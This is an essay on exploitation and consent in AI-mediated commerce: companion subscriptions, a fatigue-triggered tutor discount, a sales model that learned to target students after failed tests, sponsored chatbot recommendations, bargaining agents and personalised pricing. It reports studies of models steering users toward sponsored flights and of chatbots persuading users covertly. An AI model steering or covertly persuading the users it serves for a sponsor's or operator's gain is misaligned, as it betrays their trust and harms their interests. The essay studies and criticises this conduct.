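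A blind user whose assistant has learned to sort her medical letters might be in a much worse position. If refusing the upgrade meant she could no longer manage her treatment, her consent would be doubtful. For Wertheimer, it would also matter whether she has a right to a copy of her history, perhaps under the operator's own terms. If she does, the operator resembles the pharmacist who wanted $50 for medicine he was supposed to give away.

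In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski proposes identifying coercion without first deciding who has which rights, and then treating its moral importance as a matter of degree. This approach suits the case well because the operator restricts both women's options in the same way but does something far more serious to the second.

### A companion that starts to charge for closeness

A lonely man talks to an AI companion every night for three months without paying. The operator then moves the companion's affectionate manner and its memory of past conversations to a plan that costs $30 a month. On the free plan, the companion will still chat politely but won't remember their earlier conversations, so he subscribes.

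He would have paid up to $50, so he gains $20 a month compared with losing the companion he knows. But suppose $35 of that $50 is to avoid the distress of losing it, and $15 is for the pleasure of its company. If he had never downloaded the app, he would have no distress to avoid, so compared with that, he is paying $30 a month for $15 worth of pleasure. The three free months were worth $45 to him, so he breaks even after three paid months, and from then on he would have been better off never starting.

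Whether the deal benefits him therefore depends on what we compare it with. He gains compared with having the free months but no subscription, but he eventually loses if we treat the free months and the subscription as one exchange and compare it with having neither. The second comparison seems more appropriate if the operator planned the charge from the start.

The theories of coercion also disagree about his case. He expected to keep the companion for free, so by Nozick's baseline the operator is threatening to take it away. By Frankfurt's baseline, whether this is a threat depends on whether we remove only the new charge or the operator's whole involvement with him. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* (Tretyakov, 2018) describes a coercive offer as a hybrid in which the thing offered is valuable only because the offerer has already put the recipient in a bad position. This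 description fits the $35 but not the $15.

In a similar example from Garnett, a man threatens to leave his partner, who is deeply in love with him, unless the partner cuts ties with a religious community. Nobody has a right to another person's love, so the ultimatum may violate no one's rights. Garnett still thinks the partner is coerced, because the man uses the fear of an unbearable loss to get his way. A strong desire alone would not be enough for coercion, since someone who can't bear to miss her favourite band is not forced to attend the concert.

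The man would likewise be coerced in Garnett's sense if he found the loss unbearable and the operator used that to make him pay. Feinberg would say that, where only a person's own interests are at stake, we should judge the pressure by that person's values, even if an outsider thinks it absurd to be so attached to software. Feinberg applied this standard even to someone with a pathological terror of being patted on the back.

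The man's consent is probably valid if he is glad to have the companion and can cancel each month. His consent is much more doubtful if he has deleted the app three times and hates needing it but can't stop using it, since he resembles Frankfurt's man who can't refuse fame. Either way, it would be wrong to hold him to a one-year contract he signed on the night the companion turned cold.

The user would have less to complain about if the operator had told him on the first day what closeness would cost after three months, though people can't easily predict how attached they will become. He could still complain that the operator charges him to relieve a need that its own product created. That complaint is strongest if the operator designed the companion to create the need, and experiments on how such apps keep their users could help show whether it did.

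### A discount at half past one in the morning

A student is revising late at night with an AI tutor that costs her $20 a month. Her typing has become slow and full of mistakes, and the operator's software infers that she is tired. It offers her a year's subscription for $180 instead of the usual $240 if she buys within ten minutes. She had planned to decide about next year at the weekend, but she buys it now. Suppose she will use it enough for it to be worth $250 to her.

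She gains $70 and pays less than other students. If she had refused, she would have kept the same monthly plan, so the operator hasn't threatened her. On Wertheimer's theory of exploitation, she has no complaint about the price. On Feinberg's spectrum, the offer looks like enticement, which doesn't make her choice less voluntary.

Yet the operator chose that moment because she was less likely to think the offer through. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can take advantage of people whose resistance to temptation has worn down, leading them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Noggle would ask whether she acted against her better judgement, and her plan to wait until the weekend suggests she did.

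The influence may also have been hidden. Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The student saw the discount and the deadline, but she had no way of knowing that her typing mistakes had triggered them. If she wouldn't have bought the subscription had the screen told her this, the offer depended on her ignorance as well as her tiredness. It would be less objectionable if the operator showed the same sale to everyone at that hour, even though many of them would be tired.

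Her consent to the purchase is probably valid. Tired adults buy things online every night, and she understood the price and what she would get for it. But many medical ethicists think that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and it would be odd if it made no difference to a customer's. Feinberg's idea is that consent can be valid for one purpose and not another. Her consent was good enough for the operator to charge her card, but not to refuse her a refund when she wakes up and changes her mind.

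If she wakes up pleased with her purchase, the wrong is small. The ten-minute limit makes it harder to excuse, because keeping the $180 price open until morning would have cost the operator little unless it expected her to say no once she had slept.

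## Who exploits when software makes the offer

A company may offer tired students a discount at 1:30 a.m. without anyone there having decided to do so. Its engineers may have trained a model to bring in revenue, and the model may have learned by trial and error which offers sell. It is then unclear whom the students should complain about.

We need a better test than the late-night discount, because that student paid less than everyone else. Suppose the operator sells its tutor for $20 a month, or for $90 a month with some practice papers that cost the operator almost nothing. The operator trains a sales model to maximise revenue per student. The model ends up mentioning only the $90 plan to students who have just failed a practice test, because they seldom ask whether there is anything cheaper. It never lies, and each student who buys is better off than she would be with no tutor. No employee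 chose this method, and none knows about it for several months.

### Who benefits

On most accounts, an exploiter has to gain something from the deal. The operator gains an extra $70 a month from each of these students. Whether the model gains anything depends on what counts as a benefit.

Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, distinguishes two views of what it takes to benefit from a deal. On the subjective view, a deal benefits someone only if it helps satisfy a goal or desire they actually have; on the objective view, it must promote their real interests. Ehring denies that exploiters must benefit objectively, which is plausible for people. If the company's founder overcharges students because she wants to be richer than her brother, and the money ruins her life, it would be odd to conclude that she never exploited anyone.

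If an exploiter must objectively benefit, the sales model probably doesn't qualify, because it is hard to see how higher revenue could be good for the model itself. Ehring's view drops that requirement, but the model would still need goals to count as an exploiter. Its behaviour tends towards higher revenue, but a thermostat's behaviour also tends towards a set temperature, and few people would say that a thermostat benefits when the room warms up.

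The exploiter also needn't keep the gains. In Wertheimer's example, a Legal Aid lawyer advises her client to reject a generous settlement because she wants to test a new legal doctrine that would help many other people. Malmqvist and Szigeti say in *Exploitation and Joint Action* that winning could count as a benefit to the lawyer because it is her goal. A model could benefit in the same way from its operator's revenue, but only if it really has goals.

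### If nearly every deal is unfair

Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, argues that gaining unfairly isn't enough to make someone an exploiter, because almost everyone does it. He imagines paying $5 for a return bus ticket on his way to work. The most he would pay depends on the weather and on whether he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same. A fixed fare will therefore usually fail to divide the gains fairly, whatever the fair division is. The fare is unfair to him on some mornings and to the bus company on others, and usually nobody can tell which.

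The same problem arises with the tutor. If the tutor costs $10 to provide and every student pays $20, the provider and a student gain equally only if the most that student would have paid is $30. Theories based on a deal's history don't avoid the difficulty. Ferguson quotes Steven Walt's objection that most property has some injustice in its past, so Steiner's theory would make most unequal exchanges exploitative.

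If exploitation were just unfair dealing, sweatshops would differ from bus rides only in degree. We also couldn't blame exploiters in the many cases where we don't know which side gained too much. Ferguson doubts that greater vulnerability explains the difference, because people who pick rags for a living are often more vulnerable than sweatshop workers, yet sweatshops are the standard example of exploitation.

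Vrousalis avoids these problems by denying that exploitation has to be unfair. In reply, Ferguson imagines a version of the pit case in which the passer-by asks only a fair price for pulling the woman out, and finds it hard to see how that could be exploitation. Ferguson therefore keeps unfairness as one condition and adds another about the exploiter's state of mind.

Ferguson finds the second condition by ruling out stricter ones. Exploiters needn't intend to gain unfairly. A retailer might open a shop in a region for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will underpay the staff, and still deserve blame. Exploiters also needn't know that the deal is unfair. Ferguson imagines a man who thinks it is unfair to charge prices ending in odd numbers on Tuesdays, and who sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. He is right that the sale is unfair, but his reason is too poor for the belief to count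 as knowledge. Exploiters needn't even believe that the deal is unfair. A seller who thinks exploitation is all about domination might believe that he wrongs his customer without thinking his price unfair.

Ferguson concludes that A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. Culpable unawareness covers slaveholders who thought slavery was natural but should have known better. The hardest case is a slaveholder who has doubts and studies the question but finds only books defending slavery. Ferguson accepts that this man does not exploit his slaves if he is really innocent, though he still wrongs them. People can't easily use this as a loophole, because avoiding the evidence would normally make their ignorance culpable.

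### A method no employee chose

Suppose the $90 plan is unfair to the students who buy it. A sales model that only adjusts numbers can't believe that it wrongs them. It can't be negligent either, since that would mean it ought to have known better. The case would be less clear if a language model wrote in its working notes that these students were easy to overcharge, because we would have to decide whether writing that amounts to believing it.

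The operator is easier to judge. At first it doesn't know what the model is doing, so it exploits the students only if it is to blame for not knowing. I think it probably is. It chose to reward revenue, which can rise because the tutor improves or because the model gets better at selling to students when they are upset. It also has a record of every sale, and could have compared what students bought after passing a test with what they bought after failing one.

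A company that looked hard and found nothing would have a better defence, since the model might rely on a combination of hundreds of signals that nobody could recognise as distress. On Ferguson's account, the company would then gain unfairly without exploiting anyone, though it might still owe the students their money back. Once an employee works out the pattern and tells the managers, the company can't plead ignorance if it carries on.

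Knowledge can also be spread across a company. One employee may know that sales jump after failed tests, and another that students complain about never seeing the cheaper plan. Ferguson says that we can blame a group only if it acts as an agent in its own right, and Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that the conditions for this are demanding. A company with managers who set targets and review results is at least more likely to meet them than a social class is. Even if companies can't have beliefs, managers can be negligent in never bringing the two employees' information together.

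Ferguson later argued that valid consent overrides unfairness. If that's right, even an operator that knew exactly what its model was doing would wrong these students only if something invalidated their consent. The students knew the price and what they would get for it. Their best argument against the validity of their consent would be that they didn't know the same company sold almost the same thing for $20.

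### Sharing in someone else's exploitation

Malmqvist and Szigeti consider people who benefit from exploitation without making the deal themselves. Their main example is a man who hires a migrant woman to do his housework. She can't afford to refuse, so he pays her much less than other cleaners would charge. They then describe three versions of the man's son:

- One son receives some of the savings as a gift and has no idea where the money came from. He is an innocent beneficiary, though he may owe the woman something once he finds out.
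- Another keeps demanding money and tells his father to cut his household costs, he doesn't care how. He contributes to the exploitation and deserves blame, but he isn't an exploiter himself.
- The third lives at home. He suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys the meals she cooks. He exploits her jointly with his father.

Malmqvist and Szigeti use Michael Bratman's theory of acting together to separate the last two sons. Each person must intend that they act jointly and must adjust to what the other does, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. The difference affects what the sons owe. The demanding son should give up the money and probably pass it on to the woman. The son at home should also admit what he and his father did together, apologise for it and help his father put it right.

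Malmqvist and Szigeti say that when someone acts merely as another's proxy, perhaps without knowing that the deal is exploitative, the party behind the proxy is the direct exploiter. That seems right for a company and its sales software. An operator might compare itself to the demanding son, since it told the model to raise revenue and didn't care how. But the son avoids being an exploiter only because his father made the offer and set the terms, while the sales model makes offers in the operator's name and the students pay the operator.

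The demanding son is more like an investor who insists on higher revenue. Sponsors could resemble any of the three. A lender might benefit because a chatbot happens to favour its loans, without asking for this. It might press the operator to bring in more customers by whatever means. Or it might help write the instructions that steer people who are short of money towards its loans, which would make it a joint exploiter.

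### Sellers and advisers

The sales model works for the operator, and a sensible student will expect it to push the operator's products. An AI system can also advise users on what to buy from other sellers who pay for its recommendations, or it can bargain with sellers on a user's behalf. One assistant might sell, advise and bargain in a single conversation.

A duty of loyalty requires advisers to put the client's interests ahead of their own and those of anyone else who pays them. One argument for imposing this duty on AI advisers is that people ask for advice when they can't easily judge for themselves, so they are less wary than they would be with a salesman. The Legal Aid client needs a lawyer because she can't tell that the settlement is generous, and the lawyer can mislead her for the same reason.

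In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Because companies present chatbots as assistants, users expect this cooperation from them. Wu and colleagues infer that a chatbot should recommend what suits the user, disclose sponsorship and not hide prices. They note that US regulators already object to rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

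The researchers tested how models handle the conflict by asking 23 of them to act as a travel company's booking assistant. The instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but left the decision to them. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

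Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models, mostly small ones that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. That figure is uncertain, because the rate for the same replies ranged from 47% to 71% depending on which AI model graded them. In another test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned payday lending to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. That count comes from a keyword search, so it could include a few warnings against such loans.

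When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the sponsored flight changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points. The model doesn't seem to be pursuing its operator's profit, which is another reason not to treat it as the one that benefits.

Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. But the variation between models matters for blame, because an operator could roughly triple the number of customers it steered to the more expensive flight by choosing one model over another, with the same instructions. Now that results like these are public, an operator that never tests its model can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect a problem.

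### Whether people notice sponsored advice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

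| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

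The labels and warning may have reduced persuasion a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbots rarely made things up. They mostly praised the sponsored books, raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. The last two tactics were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A rule that only required advisers to tell the truth and label sponsored products would therefore miss much of what worked.

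A drop in answer quality is also unlikely to alert users to sponsorship. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing chatbots to include advertisements lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

One sign of whether the persuasion left people worse off is how many kept their book when the researchers offered to swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% did, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. I think it is weaker evidence than that. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice, and nobody had spent their own money. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly changed in the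 search group.

### Should an adviser meet a stricter standard than a seller?

One argument against a stricter standard is that sponsors pay for advice that users get free. Someone with no other adviser may be better off with a biased one, and a strict duty of loyalty might leave her with none. Shop assistants also give advice, and nobody expects them to send customers to a cheaper shop.

Another argument is that users can protect themselves. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. When they instead changed the operator's instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell less, from 45% to 26%.

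But besides asking for a table, the request told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight, which was almost bound to work because the sponsored flight was always more expensive. A similar request without a table cut the rate to 2.4% for the downloadable models. Asking for the cheapest option wouldn't help someone choose a novel or a doctor. It also helps only people who already suspect the advice, and fewer than a quarter of the participants whose chatbot tried to persuade them without a warning reported noticing any bias.

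Customers know that a shop assistant works for the shop. The comparison suggests that how much loyalty an operator owes users should depend on what it invites them to rely on. If the sales model introduces itself as the company's sales assistant, it may promote the $90 plan and ignore rival tutors. But if a student asks the tutor that has been teaching her calculus which plan she needs, she is asking for advice, and it should tell her about the $20 one. The operator could lower her expectations by making clear at the start that the tutor also sells plans. Given what Salvi and colleagues found, a small label beside the $90 plan wouldn't be enough.

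### Agents that bargain for the user

Even a fully loyal agent may get its user a bad deal when it bargains for her. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o.

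The researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing they examined. When a weaker model bought from a strong one, it paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. When it sold to a strong one, it earned 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did. The average payment was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so a few expensive properties probably account for much of these differences.

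Some agents also failed their users in more basic ways. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in almost 12% of cases. Other agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible.

These were simulations, so no users could have noticed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave agents $100 each to trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them. The company ran the market four times with the same people and carried out the trades from only one run. In two of the runs, each person had an even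 chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap was more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so users with the weaker model couldn't easily make up the difference.

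The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, but some of them may have noticed. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and they may have judged prices more generously than they would in a shop.

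According to Ferguson, employees with Opus didn't exploit colleagues with Haiku, even if they gained unfairly, because nobody knew which model they had. A retailer would not have that excuse if its software detected that a customer was using a weak agent and held out for a higher price because of it. The customer would also have a complaint against the company that supplied her agent if that company had taken money from the retailer to give her a weaker one.

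## Prices set for one buyer

A ship that has lost all its anchors in a storm meets another ship with one to spare. Without an anchor the crew can't safely come near the shore, so their captain would pay almost anything for one. Locke thought the seller should charge no more than he would charge a ship that was not in distress.

That price can still be high. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) explains that the seller may allow for how far he has to sail, the season, and the risk of going without a spare. He doesn't have to match the price of anchors in port, but he may not add anything for the other captain's desperation.

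A seller with enough data about a buyer may know she is in distress without seeing it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) includes the examples of a hotel that charges a guest more because her data suggest she is travelling to a funeral, and a shop that charges more for security cameras because court filings show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime. As in Locke's example of the anchor, these sellers charge more because of the buyer's distress. The Commission offers the examples as illustrations and doesn't accuse any company of these practices.

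Guzmán and Munger add numbers to another of Locke's cases, which shows his reasoning more clearly. A man values his horse at £40 because he is fond of it, though similar horses sell for £20 at the nearest market. A stranger in a great hurry would pay £70. If the stranger had valued the horse at only £40, the owner would have sold it to him for that. So if the owner asks £50, he is charging extra only because the stranger needs the horse more. Locke held that a seller may value his goods as he likes "provided he makes no distinction of buyers".

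Guzmán and Munger point out that this rule, taken literally, would make ordinary bargaining immoral whenever there is only one seller. On their reading, it would also be unjust to the rich to charge them 10 shillings a bushel for corn while charging the poor 5, so the rule would count against student discounts as well as funeral prices. They suggest a looser rule, under which the highest fair price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, treat the nonworseness claim and the requirement that a deal be truly voluntary as conflicting considerations that any account of fair exchange must balance.

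They also draw a practical method from Locke, which is to negotiate as if the weaker party were not in distress. A company could try this by keeping information about funerals, illnesses and crimes out of its pricing software. That might not be enough, because the software could learn that people who book a single night at short notice, in a town they have never visited, will pay more. It would then charge mourners extra without any record of a funeral.

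### Five buyers

Suppose five people want an AI service that costs nothing to supply. They value it at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 a month.

If the operator has to charge everyone the same price, its best price is $30, at which three people buy and it earns $90. It would earn $80 at either $20, with four buyers, or $40, with two. But if it knows the most each person would pay, it can charge each of them $1 less than that.

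| Value to the buyer | Gain at a single price of $30 | Personalised price | Gain at that price | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $0 (doesn't buy) | $9 | $1 | +$1 |
| $20 | $0 (doesn't buy) | $19 | $1 | +$1 |
| $30 | $0 | $29 | $1 | +$1 |
| $40 | $10 | $39 | $1 | −$9 |
| $50 | $20 | $49 | $1 | −$19 |
| Total | $30 | $145 | $5 | −$25 |

All five people are better off than with no deal. Compared with the single price, three of them gain $1 each and the other two lose $28 between them, a net loss of $25. The total surplus rises from $120 to $150 because the two people who used to go without the service now have it. The operator earns $55 more, which is the whole $30 increase plus the $25 the buyers lose.

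So personalised pricing helps most of these buyers but is bad for buyers as a group. People who argue about the practice often mention only one of these effects.

The example leaves out why the service is worth more to some people. The $50 buyer might be a rich enthusiast, and then personalised prices look rather like a tax on the well-off that funds access for everyone else. Or she might be blind and poor, and need the service to read her letters. Willingness to pay is a bad guide to wealth when it reflects need. Another of the FTC's examples is a grocery chain that charges a customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in her home. Her family may well have less money to spare than a childless couple who could easily go without milk.

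It also leaves out the cost of building and running the service. Suppose this is $100 a month, however many people use it. A single price can bring in at most $90, so nobody would get the service. Personalised prices bring in $145, and if they are the only way to keep the service going, all five buyers have reason to want them.

But the operator could also cover its $100 in fixed costs by charging each person two-thirds of what the service is worth to them. The buyers would then keep $50 between them, instead of the $5 they keep when it leaves them $1 each. High fixed costs can justify charging people different prices, but not charging everyone nearly the most they would pay.

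### Who objects to what

Someone who accepts the nonworseness claim has no objection to any of the five prices if the buyers consent. The operator had no duty to sell to the $50 buyer at all, even if she wishes that everyone paid $30.

But her consent may be invalid if she was deceived. Susser notes that buyers rarely know when or how a seller has personalised a price, which makes it hard to compare shops. If the $50 buyer assumes that everyone pays $49, and the operator knows she does, she has agreed to the price under a false impression that the operator could easily have corrected. Whether this counts as deception depends on what she could reasonably expect. People expect insurers to set a different price for each customer, but few would expect a chatbot subscription to be priced that way.

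Under theories of fair division, the amounts charged are unfair, even with a single price. If the gains were split equally, the five buyers would pay $5, $10, $15, $20 and $25, for a total of $75. By this standard, all three people who pay the single price of $30 are overpaying, including the one who gains nothing from the purchase. Wertheimer's fair market price would be the same for everyone and close to the cost of supply, so he could also object to both the $30 and the $49.

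On other accounts, whether the price is exploitative depends on why the $50 buyer would pay so much. If she needs the service to read her post, Goodin could say that the operator presses its advantage over someone who depends on it, and Valdman that it takes an excessive benefit from someone who can't reasonably refuse. If she is an enthusiast who could do without it, both have little basis for objecting, even though she pays the same $49 and keeps the same $1. Sample would ask whether she goes short of food to pay. Steiner would object only if an earlier injustice had worsened the terms she could get.

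Vrousalis's view is harder to apply, because a seller can know how much someone will pay without having power over her. But some of the data that sellers might use is about that power. The FTC imagines a ride company that charges a passenger more because she has none of its competitors' apps on her phone. The company would be estimating how easily she could get a ride from someone else, rather than how much she wants the ride.

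Most of these positions could therefore allow personalised prices if the prices were lower or the software did not use the wrong sort of facts. Locke's rule against distinguishing between buyers is unusual because it prohibits personalised pricing itself.

### Moriarty and Steinberg on fairness

Two business ethicists have argued that personalised pricing is unfair, for different reasons.

In *Why Online Personalized Pricing Is Unfair* (2021), Jeffrey Moriarty objects to how personalized pricing divides the surplus from an exchange. A retailer that charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay takes almost all of it. The $50 buyer keeps 2% of the surplus from her deal, and the operator keeps the rest.

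In *Big Data and Personalized Pricing* (2020), Etye Steinberg accepts that personalized pricing could make people more equal in welfare and resources, and could raise social welfare overall. He still thinks it is unfair, because it undermines consumers' ability to benefit from the market and conflicts with relational equality. Relational equality is the ideal that people should deal with one another as equals, which is different from having equal amounts of anything.

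Two variations on the example separate these complaints. In the first, the operator uses everything it knows about each buyer to work out what the service is worth to her, then charges her half of that. Moriarty's argument hardly applies here, since the buyers keep half the surplus. Relational equality could still be a concern, because the operator knows each buyer's limit and she knows nothing about the operator's. In the second, the service is worth $50 to each of the five people, and the operator, which has no data on any of them, charges everyone $49. The buyers do as badly as in the original example, but the operator hasn't singled any of them out.

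The second case suggests that Moriarty's argument is really about high prices. This isn't a flaw, but it means the argument has the same problems as other theories of fair division. One is that the hiker who pays $1,000 for water keeps nearly all the surplus and still seems to have a complaint.

Steinberg's argument fits better with what people say they dislike. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, finds it offensive that sellers size consumers up for their willingness to pay. He says that consumers lose the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a seller sets the price.

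Stallholders have always sized up their customers, as one reply points out, but a customer at a market stall can size up the stallholder too. She can see how much stock he has left at closing time, and she can walk away slowly to give him time to lower his price. If each of the five buyers had a capable AI agent bargaining for her, that might restore some of the balance.

The $10 buyer poses a more serious problem for Steinberg. This buyer gets the service only because the operator charges people different prices, and she may not care that it knows her limit. It would be strange to protect her standing as an equal by charging more than she can pay. A possible compromise is to let buyers decide what to reveal. Someone who shows a student card to get a lower price also gives the seller information about herself, but she chooses to, and she knows how it affects the price. This wouldn't help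 people who are short of money and have no card to prove it.

### When the buyer is wrong about the value

The discussion so far has assumed that each buyer knows what the service is worth to her. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill dropped that assumption in a 2019 article on algorithmic price discrimination. How much people will pay depends on their preferences and their beliefs, some of which are false. A pricing algorithm that learns from purchases estimates only how much people will pay, and it can do this without determining whether their beliefs are true.

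Suppose the buyer willing to pay $50 overestimates the service, which is worth only $35 to her. At the single price of $30 she would gain $5. At $49 she loses $14, so she would have been better off with no deal. This is no longer mutually beneficial exploitation, so the operator cannot use the nonworseness claim to defend the price.

A single price can also make mistaken buyers lose money. Someone who thinks the service is worth $40, when it is really worth $20, will buy it at $30 and lose $10. But she pays no more than $30, however much she overestimates the service. A personalised price rises by a dollar for every extra dollar she overestimates it. At $39 she loses $19, and if she had thought the service was worth $60, she would pay $59 and lose $39.

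Personalised pricing can look better when buyers undervalue the service. If someone thinks the service is worth $10 when it is really worth $40, she won't buy it at a single price of $30, but a personalised price of $9 leaves her $31 better off. These mistakes are unlikely to balance out the opposite ones, because the operator has an incentive to correct buyers who undervalue its product, while it profits from those who overvalue it.

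People seem likely to overestimate how much they will use an AI subscription. A student who signs up for a year of tutoring in September may imagine herself using it every evening, but the operator can see how many of last year's students had stopped by November. It may then know better than she does how much she will use the service, and on Ferguson's account of exploitation it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known. Billing by the month, or refunding months in which she never logged in, would remove much of the problem while still letting the operator personalise its prices.

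### How much of this happens

The FTC says in its draft that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. There is good evidence that companies can personalise prices profitably, but much less evidence that they commonly do so.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, reports the best-known experiment. For the experiment, ZipRecruiter, which charges employers to advertise jobs, quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted how each type of customer would respond to a given price. They then tested the model's personalised prices on other customers.

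Replacing the company's existing price with the most profitable single price raised its expected profit by 55%, and personalising prices raised it by a further 19%. More than 60% of customers were better off with personalised prices than with that single price, although customers as a group were worse off. The pattern is much the same in the five-buyer example, where three of the five gain.

Most of the extra profit came from charging a better single price, which required no data about individuals. The customers were also businesses, and a firm that is hiring may shop around more carefully than someone buying milk. The results are weak evidence about vulnerable people or buyers who are wrong about what they are getting.

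In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings from a study of companies that supply pricing tools to retailers. These companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothes shops. The staff found that the tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items she left in her basket without buying. The findings show what retailers could buy, but the staff used hypothetical examples to explain how the tools might affect shoppers. Some of those examples were about which products a shopper sees first, which is closer to the sales model that mentions only its $90 plan than to a price set for one person.

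Later that year Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had several hundred volunteers check the prices of the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery app. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. At one shop in Washington, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

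Those results made many people suspect personalised pricing, but they don't show that the prices were based on personal data. Instacart said it was testing prices at random, and it stopped the tests that December. If the prices were random, the shopper who paid $4.79 got a higher price by chance, not because of her personal data. She might still object that the app never told her that her neighbours were paying less. Dubé and Misra also used random tests to get the data for their personalised prices, so a company that runs such tests has taken the first step towards personalised pricing, even if it doesn't intend to go further.

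Prices can also depend on where the shopper is. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which Target's app listed a television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park. According to Smalley, Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over location-based prices. Location-based pricing is cruder than pricing to one person's limit, since everyone standing in the same place may have seen the same price. It could still serve the same purpose, because someone who has already driven to the shop is less likely to go elsewhere.

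New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said that a major ride company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way of getting home. This is the allegation closest to Locke's anchor example. Many of the companies under suspicion deny using personalised prices, and Smalley considers the public evidence limited. More may come out soon, because on 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including airlines, ride-sharing firms and food-delivery firms, to hand over detailed information about how they use personal data in pricing.

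Competition should limit how far this can go, however well a seller knows its buyers. But the FTC cites work by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market have the data to personalise prices than when all or none do. A rival's low price also helps only the people who look for it, and a seller may try to predict who will.

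### The law in early December 2026

American states and cities have acted quickly on this practice, given how little anyone knows about its scale. Most of the details below come from *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

| Place | What the measure does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York State, disclosure act | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm set a price using the buyer's personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
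| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Would ban most personalised pricing of goods and services | Passed on 4 June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge one consumer more for food exempt from sales tax | Signed on 28 April 2026; in force since 1 October |
| Connecticut | Bans the practice for retailers and delivery services; most others selling online must disclose increases | Signed on 4 June 2026; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
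| New Jersey | Bans the practice for groceries, including household goods and pet food | Signed on 23 July 2026; takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
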